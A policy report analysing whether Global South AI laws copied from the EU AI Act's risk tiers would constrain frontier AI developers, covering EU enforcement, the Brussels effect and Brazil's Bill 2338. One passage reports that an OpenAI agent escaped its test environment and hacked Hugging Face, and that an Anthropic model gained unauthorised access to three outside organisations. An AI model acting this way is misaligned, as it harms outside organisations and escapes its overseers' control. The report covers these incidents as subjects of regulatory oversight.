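# Will Global South AI laws modelled on the EU's risk tiers constrain frontier AI developers?

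## What it means for a law to constrain a frontier AI developer

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, sorts AI systems by the risk their use creates and imposes heavier duties on those with higher risk. Governments in the Global South (loosely, Latin America, Africa and developing Asia) have since drafted or passed AI laws that borrow this structure. The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha (2025), in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*, observed that countries in other regions were already studying the Act as a possible model, some to adapt it and others to depart from it deliberately. Whether such laws would change anything the developers of the most capable AI models do is a separate question from whether they are good for the countries that pass them.

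Only a few companies are frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These models can do many different tasks, and other firms can build them into their own products. OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco. Google and Meta have theirs elsewhere in California, though Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, is in London. DeepSeek, one of the best known Chinese developers, is in Hangzhou, and Mistral, the EU's most prominent developer, is in Paris. None of them has its headquarters in Brazil, Chile, Peru, Vietnam, Kazakhstan, India or any African country. (Some lists of the Global South include China, which regulates its developers under its own rules.) A regulator in Brasília or Santiago who wants to change how one of these companies behaves is dealing with a foreign firm whose engineers and senior managers mostly work elsewhere.

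### The four tiers classify uses

Smuha describes the AI Act as essentially a product-safety law, which treats AI systems as products that their makers must make safe. The Act has four tiers. The top tier consists of prohibited practices, such as social scoring, which rates people by their behaviour or personal characteristics. The second covers high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applicants' CVs, whose developers must assess risks, control the quality of the data, keep logs, write documentation and provide for human oversight. The third imposes only transparency duties. For example, the developer of a customer-service chatbot must make sure people know they are talking to a machine. The fourth covers minimal-risk systems, such as spam filters, and adds no new duties. The European Commission, the EU's executive, puts the vast majority of AI systems now in use in Europe in this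 tier.

The tiers classify "specific uses of AI", according to the Council of the EU's guide *Artificial intelligence act*. Suppose one firm builds a large language model into a spam filter, another into a chatbot, a third into a CV sorter, and a city government uses it to score its residents. The four systems fall into four different tiers even though they use the same model. A system's tier is therefore no guide to how capable the model is, how carefully its developer tested it, or how easily a thief could copy it.

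The duties also apply to different parties. In the hiring example, the heavy duties apply to the company that built the CV sorter (the "provider" in the Act, called the "developer" here), and some lighter ones apply to the employer that uses it (the "deployer"). The company that trained the underlying model may be neither the developer nor the deployer.

### The chapter on general-purpose models

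The Act sets out duties on frontier models in a chapter on general-purpose models, separate from the risk tiers. The Commission's draft of April 2021 had no rules for such models. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, during the negotiations, and Smuha says the rapid spread of generative AI that followed pushed the EU to add them. The negotiators reached a compromise that included these rules in December 2023.

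The chapter has a lower and an upper level. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* explains that Commission guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and its training used more than 10^23 computing operations. The duties at the lower level are mostly paperwork. The European Commission's *Article 53* requires every developer of such a model to keep technical documentation on its training, testing and evaluation, and to provide it to the authorities on request. Developers must also give firms that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of open-source models are exempt from the documentation and information duties unless their models belong to the upper level.

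That upper level is for models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk that is specific to the most capable models and affects the EU market through their reach or through harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society at large. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model enters the class if it has what the Act calls high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission designates it as equivalent, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. Since capabilities are hard to measure, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations in total. A chip that performs a thousand trillion operations a second would need more than three hundred years to reach that total, while ten thousand such chips would need about twelve days. The Commission may move the threshold as technology changes, and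 its fact page lists the figure as under review.

Developers of models with systemic risk must notify the European Commission, evaluate their models, test them against deliberate attack, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft and intrusion. These risks include help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, offensive hacking, large-scale manipulation, and loss of human control, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

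If a legislature copies the Act's risk tiers but leaves out its chapter on general-purpose AI models, the resulting law will cover uses such as hiring software, credit scoring and police cameras. Most of its duties will fall on banks, employers, ministries and the firms that supply them. That may be exactly what the legislature wants, but to regulate the training and release of frontier models themselves, it also needs something like the omitted chapter.

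Laws that regulate uses of AI can also bind frontier developers, because these companies sell finished products too. The duty to tell users that they are talking to a machine, for example, applies to OpenAI as the maker of ChatGPT. A prohibition can also affect how models are trained. In July 2026 the EU added a ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers systems made for that purpose, as well as any system that foreseeably and reproducibly produces such material and lacks reasonable safeguards, so it extends to general image generators. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lists data cleaning and refusal training (training a model to decline certain requests) among the possible safeguards. A law on uses can therefore lead a developer to change a model if it bans an output that a general-purpose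 model will readily produce.

### The timetable, and what the Commission has done with its powers

The same regulation, known as the digital omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk tier. Legislators said this was because the technical standards for high-risk systems and the national bodies meant to supervise and certify those systems were late, and because compliance had become more burdensome than expected. They did not change the dates for general-purpose models.

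| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's powers to enforce those duties; transparency rules for chatbots and AI-generated content |
| 2 December 2026 | The ban on systems that generate intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material; machine-readable marking by generative systems that were on the market before August 2026 |
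| 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) | High-risk duties for listed uses such as hiring, credit and policing |
| 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) | High-risk duties for AI inside regulated products such as lifts and toys |

The high-risk tier is the centre of the framework that other countries are borrowing, but as of December 2026 its main duties do not yet bind anyone in Europe. There is therefore no European record of how they work. The chapter on general-purpose AI models has applied for sixteen months and been enforceable for four.

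In those four months the Commission has used only the mildest of its powers, the request for information. It can also demand access to a model for testing, order a developer to reduce a risk, impose fines and have a model withdrawn from the market. Before August its AI Office relied on what the Commission calls technical compliance dialogues, which it still describes as its first tool of choice. The first formal requests for information went out on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler (2026), a lawyer whose firm represents model developers, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of systemic-risk models received extra questions. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (2026) reported that the Commission asked how developers keep people or AI systems from stealing their models, how much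 access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. The Commission also questioned more than thirty companies about copyright. Many developers had published only sketchy summaries of their training data, or none, a year after the duty to publish them began.

During the summer an OpenAI agent, an AI system able to carry out a series of actions on its own, escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. In September a Commission spokesman said that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases (AFP, quoted in Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). By 9 October the Commission had demanded information from both companies (dpa-AFX, *KI-Angriffe*, 2026). It did so after finding that the documents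 they had volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of Euronews reporting (*EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026).

Whether the Act covers these incidents is disputed. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of models that escape during testing. The Act's wording gives some support to the doubt, because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before their developer places them on the market, meaning first makes them available to users. In November the Commission asked for more information: how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices in response. Uuk (2026), in the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports this request and describes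 an open letter urging the EU to go on to evaluations, market removal and fines. By early December the Commission had not publicly taken any of those steps.

### Constraint as a difference in conduct

In this report, a law constrains a frontier developer if it leads the developer to do something it would not otherwise have done, or to give up something it would have done. The comparison is with a world that is identical except that the country never adopted the law. That world still includes the EU's AI Act, the rules of the developer's home government, the developer's own safety policy, its customers' demands and its fear of lawsuits.

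This is a stricter test than compliance, because a company can comply fully with a law without changing anything it does. A law can also change what a company does without the company ever complying, if it withdraws its product from the country instead.

Nobody can observe what developers would have done without the law, and the European incidents show how hard this makes it to identify the law's effect. Suppose that OpenAI and Anthropic tell the Commission that they have tightened their testing environments since the summer. They may have done so because of the AI Act, or because they were embarrassed or their own engineers were alarmed. If embarrassment or alarm was the reason, the law only made them write the letter. The best evidence of constraint is a change that other causes would not have produced: one that a company makes in a single country, just before a deadline, or only after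 a regulator has rejected its first answer.

Constraints also differ greatly in strength, which a yes-or-no answer would hide. The strongest are those that change how a model is trained. Because training a frontier model is expensive and a developer generally serves the same model everywhere, a change made to comply with one country's law reaches users in all the others. The next strongest are those that delay or prevent a model's release. A worldwide delay is serious for a developer, but holding a model back from one mid-sized market leaves the model unchanged and may mainly hurt that market's own users.

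Disclosure, to a regulator or to the public, demands less of a developer, although the thin training-data summaries in Europe suggest that even a light duty can go largely unmet while nobody enforces it. Payment covers fines, fees and money owed to rights holders. It affects only the company's finances, unless the sum is large enough to make doing something else cheaper. Finally, a developer can change its product for one country by adding a label, filtering outputs or switching off a feature, and leave the underlying model as it was. Constraints on training and release are the ones that matter to someone worried about hacking or loss of control, though someone worried about how a chatbot treats Brazilian teenagers might reasonably prefer the filter.

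If a country requires developers of powerful models to submit technical documentation on training, testing and evaluation, a frontier developer might simply translate the file it already keeps for the EU. The law would not then constrain the developer in the weightier ways, because the developer would not have changed its training, delayed a release or altered a product. Whether the law would force new disclosure is less clear. The EU file is confidential, and the developer hands it over only when an authority asks. If the new regulator would otherwise never have seen it, the law adds a small constraint, because a second government learns how the developer tested its model. If the document were instead the public summary of training content, which anyone can download, the law would add no constraint.

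The constraint grows if the regulator reads the file, finds it inadequate and obtains answers that the EU never requested. If the EU postpones or repeals the duty behind the file, a copy of that duty elsewhere becomes a constraint in its own right, because the developer no longer has to write the document for the EU. The omnibus makes this a real possibility for the high-risk tier, where a country that brings such duties into force before December 2027 will be requiring things that the EU does not yet require.

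### The argument for "yes"

The case that tiered laws in the Global South will constrain frontier developers rests on five premises.

1. Enactment: a legislature passes the law and its duties take effect. The sections on Brazil, on Chile, Peru, Vietnam and Kazakhstan, and on India and the African Union's members test this country by country.
2. Coverage: the law places duties on frontier models themselves, and not only on listed uses such as hiring. The section on whether the laws cover frontier models tests this.
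3. Reach: the duties bind a company with no establishment in the country, as the EU's do. The section on developers based abroad tests this.
4. Enforcement: a regulator can make disobedience cost more than obedience. Two sections test this, one on the regulators' means and one on how technology companies have responded to orders from Global South governments.
5. Additional demands: the law requires something that the developer is not already doing, whether under the AI Act, under the EU's voluntary code of practice or by its own choice. The section on what the laws would add to existing rules tests this.

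If all five premises hold, the conclusion follows, because the developer either does the new thing the law requires or leaves the market, and both are changes in conduct. But all five together can be unlikely even when each one is likely. If each premise has a four-in-five chance of holding, given that the earlier ones hold, the chance that all five hold is 0.8^5, or about one in three.

The first four premises are not strictly necessary. Companies sometimes obey laws that nobody enforces, to protect their reputation or to keep a government as a customer, and a bill can influence a developer before it passes. If one of these premises fails, the argument is weaker but may still hold. The argument does depend on the fifth premise, because a law that requires only what a developer already does cannot constrain it, however well the law is drafted and enforced. The more closely a country copies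 the EU's chapter on general-purpose models, the surer it can be that its law covers frontier developers, but the less the law is likely to add to what they already do. How closely governments copy European rules depends partly on their reasons for copying, which scholars study as part of the Brussels effect.

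## How European rules come to be copied abroad

Legal borrowing happens when lawmakers in one country adopt rules written in another. The legal historian Alan Watson, who popularised the term "legal transplants" for such rules in the 1970s, thought that most legal change came about this way. His best-known critic, Pierre Legrand, argued that only a rule's wording can be transferred, because its meaning depends on the judges, officials and habits around it. Daniel Berkowitz, Katharina Pistor and Jean-François Richard later compared 49 countries and found that imported law worked better where the receiving country had adapted it, or already knew its principles, than where it had simply copied the text.

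A legislature can borrow words, structure or institutions. Words are definitions and labels, such as "provider" or "systemic risk". Structure is the arrangement of duties, such as the AI Act's four tiers and the checks that a high-risk system must pass before sale. Institutions are the bodies that apply the duties, with their staff, budgets and powers. An Argentine bill in the Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparative Table* (2025) provides a lot of structure but almost no institutions. It sorts systems into four tiers much like the EU's, and goes further than the EU by requiring an impact assessment of every system before it reaches the market. The bill leaves the executive to decide later which authority would read the assessments.

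### The Brussels effect and its five conditions

The standard explanation of why EU rules spread comes from Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University. Her article *The Brussels Effect* (Bradford 2012) argued that the EU can set standards abroad on its own. According to Columbia Law School's summary of the article, also titled *The Brussels Effect*, it does so through the market, without needing treaties or sanctions. A company that wants to sell in Europe can keep separate standards for Europe and elsewhere, but a single standard is often cheaper. The Brussels effect is called de facto when companies follow the EU's rules worldwide, and de jure when other states write those rules into their own law.

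In Bradford's theory, companies also drive much of the de jure effect: having paid to meet the EU's standard, they lobby for similar laws elsewhere. This part of the theory doesn't fit frontier AI in the Global South well. OpenAI, for example, has few Colombian competitors that an AI Act would burden, and no obvious reason to want one there. A Global South legislature that copies the EU's Act is probably acting for its own reasons, which the phrase "Brussels effect" tends to obscure. The privacy scholar Graham Greenleaf complains on similar grounds that the term is used loosely. His *EU AI Act* separates four different effects, one of which is simply that some EU laws apply directly to companies abroad.

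*Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?* (Almada, 2025) lists Bradford's five conditions for the market-driven effect. A country does not meet all of them just by copying the text of an EU law.

| Condition | What it means | What a country gets by copying the text |
|---|---|---|
| Market size | Companies would rather comply than lose the market | Nothing; its market stays the same size |
| Regulatory capacity | The authorities can design rules and impose them | Legal powers, but no staff or expertise |
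| Strict rules | A company that meets them will usually meet other countries' rules too | The strictness, unless the legislature dilutes it |
| Inelastic target | The thing under regulation cannot easily escape; consumers stay put where capital would leave | Little, but its own consumers stay put too |
| Non-divisibility | A separate version for one market is impossible or too expensive | Nothing; this depends on the product |

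Tech Policy Press' *Colombia Is Preparing a Poor Copy of the EU's AI Act* also argues that the European original depends on a market of hundreds of millions of people, experienced authorities and a lot of money. Brazil is better placed than most countries. WhatsApp alone has more than 124 million users there, according to *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (2024), so leaving would be expensive for Meta, at least.

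Non-divisibility matters most for frontier models, and scholars disagree about whether it applies to them. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports both positions. One is that developers can easily comply differently in different markets. To comply with the GDPR, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, companies rebuilt their storage and data pipelines, and running a weaker system in other countries would then have saved them nothing. An AI model, however, can stay the same everywhere while the paperwork varies, so a developer can give European customers full documentation and everyone else the minimum. The opposing view is that the safety measures in the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose models apply to the model itself, and that customising a model for each market costs too much, so the code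 becomes the worldwide baseline for the companies that sign it.

Each position seems right about a different kind of duty. Developers can prepare separate documents for each market, but they can't separate training or most safety testing in the same way. This limits how much a country can constrain developers by copying the EU's rules. When a duty can't be separated by market, the EU's version already protects people in Brazil or Kenya, so a local copy adds little unless the EU repeals its rule or fails to enforce it. When a duty can be separated, a local copy can add something, mostly paperwork or a local product change, but the country has to rely on its own market and regulator to make developers comply.

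Evidence of the de facto effect is still limited. Euronews' *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (2026) reports on a Thomson Reuters Foundation study of 2,973 companies, in which 47% of those citing the Act in their disclosures had their headquarters outside the EU. This figure covers only companies that mention the Act, so it does not show how many foreign companies ignore it, and a company can mention a law in its annual report without changing what it does. More relevantly, Euronews adds that Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and xAI have voluntarily aligned with elements of the EU's code, which the foundation attributes to their wish to keep access to the European market.

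### What scholars predicted, and what legislatures wrote

*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) predicted both a de facto and a de jure effect for parts of the EU's AI rules, and expected the EU to have more influence than Washington or Beijing. It covered proposed changes to liability law and the draft Act, which in August 2022 did not yet have its chapter on general-purpose models. The forecast is therefore better evidence about the risk tiers than about frontier models. Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact* expected a more limited Brussels effect.

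Almada is doubtful too, partly because of an argument he developed with Anca Radu. The EU has limited powers to legislate on fundamental rights, so it wrote the AI Act largely as a product-safety law, under its power to regulate the single market. Product-safety methods suit risks that an engineer can estimate as a probability multiplied by a severity. They suit discrimination or the loss of a fair hearing much less well. A country that is free to protect rights directly may pass rules stricter than the EU's, and then a company that complies with the Act still has more to do there. A country that copies the Act instead takes over a weakness that arose from the EU's own treaties. (The objection has less force for the duties on models with systemic risk, which were among the strictest anywhere when the EU adopted them.)

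Sources disagree about how much the EU's AI Act has been copied. Brookings' *Regional cooperation crucial for AI safety and governance in Latin America* finds that the Act noticeably shaped most bills in the region. Anda Bologa's *Burying the Brussels Effect*, published by the Center for European Policy Analysis, a Washington think tank, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Looking worldwide, she found Peru's laws and two similar draft frameworks, in Brazil and Canada, and the Canadian bill had already lapsed. She attributes the limited copying to the Act's complexity, its timing and the cost of its pre-sale checks. Privacy professionals quoted in IAPP's *Latin America unlikely to see EU-style AI regulation, practitioners say* (2025) also doubted that the region would adopt the model.

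Much of this disagreement is about whether to count bills or enacted laws. Latin America had hundreds of AI bills in 2025 but hardly any laws. Vietnam and Kazakhstan have since passed tiered laws, which weakens Bologa's conclusion somewhat.

Da Silva and Garcia's *Mapping Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Latin America* provides the closest comparison of wording. It codes 124 bills from the official websites of ten legislatures by legal type, the groups they protect and the concepts they use, with the AI Act's definitions as the reference. Bills in seven countries define AI in similar ways. Those in Argentina, Brazil, Chile and Colombia follow the European vocabulary of risk, and only Brazil defines systemic risk. But the largest group, 44 bills, consists of criminal provisions, while 41 bills regulate AI's development and use. Many legislators are writing about deepfakes and fraud,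 not imitating the AI Act.

The sample has weaknesses. Brazil supplies 94 of the 124 bills, and the sample excludes bills from the executive, including the Chilean government's own tiered proposal. Da Silva and Garcia also concede that they cannot distinguish borrowing from independent convergence. Texts may also match because they share a source. The EU's definition of an AI system, for example, draws on one from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, and a Peruvian text may draw on the same one.

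Institutions have spread least. Schwab and colleagues read 101 instruments, from statutes to strategies, provision by provision, and recorded what was missing as well as what was there. Sixteen of their twenty jurisdictions address at least three of the four subjects they looked for (systemic risk, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting), but only 22% of the provisions are binding. Four in five of the responsible public bodies received their mandates before general-purpose AI became a concern. The sample includes Japan and the United Kingdom, so weak legal force is not limited to poorer countries. In the *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026), however, 78% of the coverage recorded in the Global South was non-binding, compared with 42% in the Global North.

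### Why governments copy

Trade was a strong motive for copying European data protection law. The GDPR makes it harder to send personal data to countries whose protection the European Commission has not found adequate. CEPA, which mapped GDPR-style laws, cites the wish to keep data flowing with Europe as one reason countries adopted them. Copying the AI Act brings no similar trade advantage, because a Chilean firm that sells hiring software in Spain must comply with the Act whether or not Chile has a law like it.

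Convenience, as a reason to copy EU rules, carries over better to AI. Many developing countries that lacked regulatory capacity adopted EU data law, according to *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024). A ministry with few specialists may likewise be glad to start from the AI Act's 113 articles and thirteen annexes, but the same shortage will make those articles hard to apply. The EU can help by training foreign regulators and supporting local institutions, both of which Almada lists among the ways the EU's model spreads.

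Some of the demand for European-style rules is domestic. Lawyers cited in Digital Watch's *Latin American AI proposals draw on EU risk-based regulation* think the European model fits parts of the region's existing legal culture, especially in data protection. Brazil's bill originally listed many rights, such as the right to contest an automated decision, and Smart (2025) complains in *Analyzing a Charter of Rights and Institutions to Tackle Surveillance Capitalism* that the Senate weakened the list. Prestige is harder to document as a motive because no minister cites it, but Smart notes that Argentina hosted a 2024 summit of parliamentarians on AI while most of its own bills were still in committee.

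A country's motive for copying a European law affects what happens after the law passes. Rights groups that campaigned for the law have a reason to bring complaints under it. A government that wanted to keep its data exports has to convince the European Commission that the law works. A government that wanted prestige gets most of what it wanted when the law is signed, so it has less reason to enforce it.

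*Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (Crum, 2025) contrasts the Brussels effect with a rival account, experimentalist governance, in which jurisdictions try different rules and learn from the results. On this view, the AI Act is one experiment among several, and other countries take from it what suits them. This view has some support. Chile's main bills add environmental damage to the harms they consider, and the Argentine bill's assessment of every system has no European equivalent. South Korea, though a rich country, is also instructive. It kept the language of risk but dropped the EU's heavy inspections before launch, and its maximum fine of 30 million won (about €21,000 in CEPA's conversion) is too small to matter to a frontier developer.

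Countries that adapt a European law can strengthen or weaken it, and companies lobby hardest to remove the provisions that would burden a frontier developer most.

### Laws that look right and do little

In *Looking Like a State*, the development economists Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews (2013) describe "isomorphic mimicry", in which governments adopt the outward forms of successful states elsewhere and the forms "camouflage a persistent lack of function". The analogy is to a harmless snake that gains protection by resembling a venomous one. Donors can make the problem worse. Devpolicy's *Confronting capability traps* quotes the economists' complaint that development agencies find it attractive to measure success by money spent and reforms under way.

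The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan described something similar in a 1977 article on schools and other organisations. They argued that organisations adopt structures that people around them consider proper, then shield their daily work from those structures. They called this separation decoupling. It does not require any intent to deceive. An official may sincerely believe in an AI law while the people who process licences or buy software carry on as before.

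Pritchett and colleagues also describe "premature load bearing", in which reformers place such unrealistic demands on a young institution that they undermine its ability to learn. This warning may fit AI laws better. A new agency that must supervise hiring software, credit scoring, police cameras and frontier models from its first day could fail at all of them, even if the legislature was serious about the law.

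Smart already sees mimicry in Latin America, based on 77 texts from eleven countries and a close study of four of them. In Argentina he found "regulatory mimicry" of the EU and UNESCO, and in Peru many short texts with no concrete means of enforcement. His evidence fits the theory but cannot confirm it, because he read most bills as introduced, before any committee had amended them or any regulator could have acted.

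When a law passes, a government that wants only the appearance of regulation looks much like one that is building a working regulator, because both have a good legal text and a regulator without staff. Delays don't distinguish them either, since even the EU has had to postpone its high-risk duties. The difference should appear over the following years. If the government is building an institution, the regulator's budget and technical staff will grow, detailed rules will appear, and officials will begin to use their smaller powers, first requesting documents and then objecting to what they receive. If it wants only the appearance, it will produce more strategies, councils and amendments while the budget stays flat. The strongest single piece of evidence would be an order that harmed a powerful company's interests and that the government defended when the company challenged it, because a government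 interested only in appearances would have no reason to enter that dispute.

### Data protection as the precedent

Data protection laws have existed long enough to show how such rules spread. Greenleaf counted 172 countries with data privacy laws by March 2025, starting with Sweden in 1973 (*172 countries with data privacy laws*, 2025). An average of 5.4 countries a year have joined since 2020, compared with 3.3 a year over the whole period. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, counts differently and puts the total at 144 (Apacible-Bernardo and Bushey, *Data protection and privacy laws now in effect in 144 countries*).

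According to IAPP's *Identifying global privacy laws, relevant DPAs*, 120 countries already had privacy laws in 2017, the year before the GDPR took effect, so neither number is a count of GDPR copies. Since then, the GDPR's influence has spread largely as countries rewrote older laws. Greenleaf (2025), in *Global data privacy laws 2025*, concluded for the first time that such revisions now matter more than first laws in new countries. In December 2024, for example, the parliament of Albania, a candidate for EU membership, replaced a 2008 law with one that CEPA describes as explicitly aligned with the GDPR.

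None of these totals shows how many countries enforce their laws, and enforcement can begin years after a law is passed. Brazil passed its GDPR-inspired law in 2018, put it into effect in 2020 and imposed its first fine in 2023. In 2024 its data protection authority, the ANPD, suspended a change to Meta's privacy policy that allowed the company to train AI on Brazilian users' data. India passed its law in 2023 but did not issue the rules needed to bring it into force until late 2025. IAPP's *Notes on the updated Global Privacy Law and DPA Directory* lists those rules alongside new enforcement agencies in Ecuador and Indonesia, whose laws date from 2021 and 2022. In these countries, two to five years passed between the statute and the first signs of a working system. The typical delay may well be longer, because countries that never set up an agency do not appear in news about new ones.

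That is a long time for frontier AI. ChatGPT was released four years ago. If a country had passed an AI law that day and taken as long to enforce it as Brazil took with its data protection law, it would impose its first fine in late 2027.

The subject matter also differs. A data protection authority deals with information about its own residents, so a company can comply by treating those residents differently, as Meta could by leaving Brazilians out of its training data. An AI developer can filter what Brazilian users receive, but it cannot remove a model's hacking capabilities for Brazil alone. The precedent therefore supports the weaker constraints, on disclosure and local features, better than those on training or release.

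Two things count in favour of the precedent. There are few frontier developers to oversee, whereas a data protection authority is responsible for every business that keeps customer data. Some countries also already have a regulator, set up under their data protection laws. Brazil's AI bill puts the ANPD in charge of coordinating AI regulation. The ANPD took five years to issue its first fine, but it now has procedures, staff and some experience of giving orders to Meta.

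## Brazil's AI bill and its European model

Bill 2338/2023, which would put the ANPD in charge of coordinating AI regulation, is not yet law. Brazil's Senate passed it on 10 December 2024, but the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of Congress, has not voted on it in the two years since. Because Brazil is the largest market in Latin America, it probably has the best chance of any country in the region of making frontier developers obey a tiered law.

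### From the committee of jurists to the Senate vote

In September 2021 the Chamber passed a much lighter AI bill, which consisted mostly of principles. The Senate did not vote on it. Instead, in 2022, it appointed a committee of jurists to draft a replacement. Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge of the Superior Court of Justice, led the committee with the law professor Laura Schertel Mendes. The EU was negotiating its own Act at the time, and the idea of copying its tiers was controversial. Zanatta and Rielli (2024), in *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil*, recall that much of the private sector wanted a law of principles with no risk regulation at all. (They write for Data Privacy Brasil, a rights group that helped with the drafting, so they are participants as well as observers.)

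The jurists chose risk tiers and added a list of rights for people affected by AI. Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, introduced their draft as a bill in May 2023. Senado Federal's *PL 2338/2023* (2023), as introduced, included the mitigation of "systemic risks" among its principles, and the Senate later added separate duties on general-purpose models.

A temporary Senate committee on AI then worked on the bill for more than a year. Its rapporteur, the member who writes the report and proposes the final wording, was Eduardo Gomes of the right-wing Liberal Party. He published new versions in June, July, November and December 2024, while senators filed more than 240 amendments. The committee approved his text on 5 December, and the full Senate passed it five days later without counting individual votes. Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*, the official record of the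 bill's passage, lists four senators who asked to be recorded as opposed. It also shows that the full Senate changed only the wording of Article 44. The text sent to the Chamber on 17 March 2025 is therefore in substance the one the committee approved.

### What the bill takes from the EU

The bill borrows the AI Act's risk tiers, though it calls the prohibited uses "excessive risk". It also adds the role of distributor between a system's developer and its deployer.

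| Feature | EU AI Act | Brazil's Senate text |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited uses | Eight original bans, including social scoring by anyone, emotion recognition at work and in schools, and mass scraping of facial images; since December 2026 also intimate images without consent and child sexual abuse material | Seven bans, including social scoring by public authorities, crime prediction from personal traits, autonomous weapons and child sexual abuse material |
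| High-risk list | Eight areas, which the Commission can amend, plus AI in regulated products | Twelve kinds of use, which regulators can extend |
| Classification | A developer that considers a listed system harmless must document why | Companies may carry out a preliminary assessment |
| Impact assessment | Public bodies and some private deployers assess effects on fundamental rights; developers separately check the system against the Act before sale | Developers or deployers assess effects on fundamental rights; there is no EU-style check before sale |
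| Public database | Developers register most listed systems | The authorities build a database of high-risk systems, and sector regulators may keep their own |
| Incident reports | Developers of high-risk systems report serious incidents, normally within 15 days | Companies report serious incidents on terms that regulators will set |
| Sandboxes (supervised trials of new systems) | Every member state must set up or join at least one | Regulators may authorise them |

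The Brazilian bill's prohibited tier is weaker than the EU's in some ways. For example, it would allow companies to score people by their social behaviour, which the EU prohibits. The bill restricts live facial recognition in public places, but lets the police use it to carry out arrest warrants and recapture escaped prisoners, among other things. Data Privacy Brasil opposed these provisions throughout 2024.

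On child sexual abuse material, however, the Senate acted before the EU. Gomes's report of early December 2024, *Complementação de Voto*, describes a ban on systems that are meant to enable the production of such material or that facilitate its creation. This is probably the prohibition in the bill that a frontier developer's own products could most easily breach. A regulator or court would have to decide whether a general-purpose image generator "facilitates" the creation of the material because users can misuse it.

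The high-risk list covers much the same ground as the EU's: hiring, education, essential services, emergency calls, courts, policing and borders. It also includes self-driving vehicles and medical diagnosis, which the EU covers largely through its rules on regulated products. The Senate text does not list credit scoring, although the jurists' version and the EU's list both do. It refers only to access to essential public and private services, which a regulator might decide includes bank loans.

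Regulators can add uses to the list. Gomes defended this power by arguing that a fixed list would go out of date and give companies whose risky uses were not on it an unfair advantage over those whose uses were. But he accepted part of an amendment from Senator Mecias de Jesus and required regulators to give reasons when they add a use.

The Brazilian bill departs furthest from the European model in its impact assessment. It replaces the AI Act's checks before sale with an "algorithmic impact assessment", in which the company that brings the system to market weighs the system's risks and benefits for fundamental rights and says how it will reduce the harm. Companies may choose their own method, as long as they cover the required points. This is cheaper than the European procedure and suits a country without the standards bodies and testing laboratories that European product law depends on,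 but it is also easier to do badly.

The bill could affect frontier developers even when they are not responsible for the high-risk system. Zanatta and Rielli explain that a company carrying out an assessment may request the information it needs from other companies in the supply chain. For example, a hospital in São Paulo that used a foreign model in a diagnostic tool would have a legal basis for asking the model's developer how it had tested the model. But the bill protects trade secrets, and the developer could well reply that most of the information requested is secret.

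The bill defines a serious incident more broadly than Europe does. Its definition includes grave violations of freedom of expression, the democratic process and "information integrity", a term for the reliability and diversity of the information people receive. Senator Marcos Rogério of the Liberal Party tried to delete these items because he considered them ambiguous. Gomes refused, and pointed out that the United Nations and the G20 already used the term "information integrity".

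### What is Brazilian in the bill

The AI Act mainly imposes duties on companies, whereas the Brazilian bill also gives rights to the people affected by AI systems. Whatever the system's tier, they have a right to know that they are dealing with AI, a right to privacy and a right not to suffer unlawful discrimination. If the system is high-risk, they can also demand an explanation of its decision, contest it and have a human review it. European law contains similar rights, but they are narrower and split between the AI Act and the GDPR. Brazil's data protection law already lets people request a review of an automated decision, but does not guarantee that a human will carry it out.

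Trade secrets limit the bill's right to an explanation, and companies need only honour its rights concerning high-risk systems as far as the state of the art allows. The second limit could be important for large language models because nobody can yet fully explain why one produced a particular answer. A company might therefore satisfy the bill with a general description of how its system works.

The Senate text's chapter on civil liability would make it easier for people harmed by AI systems to prove their case in court. Normally a claimant must prove that the defendant caused the harm and, in many cases, was at fault. Under the Senate text, a judge must reverse the burden of proof, so that the company has to show it was not responsible, if the victim is in a weak position to prove the case or if the way the AI system works would make proof excessively difficult. Brazilian consumer law already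 allows judges to reverse the burden for consumers, so the main beneficiaries would be people who are not customers, such as rejected job applicants. In the EU, the Commission withdrew a planned directive on AI liability in 2025, but the revised product liability rules ease the burden of proof in complex cases.

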